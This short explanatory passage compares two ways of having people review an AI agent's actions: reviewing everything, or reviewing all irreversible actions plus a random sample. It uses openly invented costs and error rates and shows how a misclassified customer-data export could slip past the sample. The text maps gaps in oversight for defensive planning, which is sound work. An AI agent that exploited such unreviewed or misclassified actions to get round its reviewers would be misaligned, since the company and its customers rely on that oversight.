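Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, of which 200 are irreversible. Reviewing every action for three minutes takes 500 hours, the work of about three full-time employees. Reviewing the 200 irreversible actions and a random sample of 300 others for ten minutes each takes about 83 hours.

The following comparison of the two plans uses invented numbers. Assume that 2% of each kind of action are wrong, and that an irreversible error costs $5,000 and any other error costs $20. The reviewer earns $40 an hour and never rejects a correct action. They catch 40% of errors if they spend three minutes on each action, and 75% if they spend ten.

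| | Review everything | Review 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time | 500 hours | 83 hours |
| Irreversible errors caught, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Other errors caught, out of 196 | 78.4 | 4.5 |
| Losses prevented | About $9,600 | About $15,100 |
| Cost of review | $20,000 | About $3,300 |

The second plan catches far fewer errors but prevents more harm, and reviewing everything costs more than it saves. The second plan would still be better if its longer reviews caught only 40% of errors. But reviewing everything would be better if the average loss from an ordinary error were above about $320 instead of $20, because the second plan leaves 9,500 actions unchecked.

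The random sample mainly measures how often the agent goes wrong, and it can miss rare problems. If one in 1,000 ordinary actions is wrong, there are about 10 errors a month, and the sample has only about a one in four chance of including any of them. Even if all 300 sampled actions are correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, or 98 errors a month. The rate could be higher still if the reviewer overlooks errors in the sample.

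The second plan also depends on sorting the actions correctly. Software might class an export of the customer list as reversible because someone can delete the file, even though nobody can take back a copy that has left the company. The export would then have about a 3% chance of being sampled, and the reviewer might see it only after the data had gone. Limiting how many records the agent can export would protect the company better than reviewing a larger sample.
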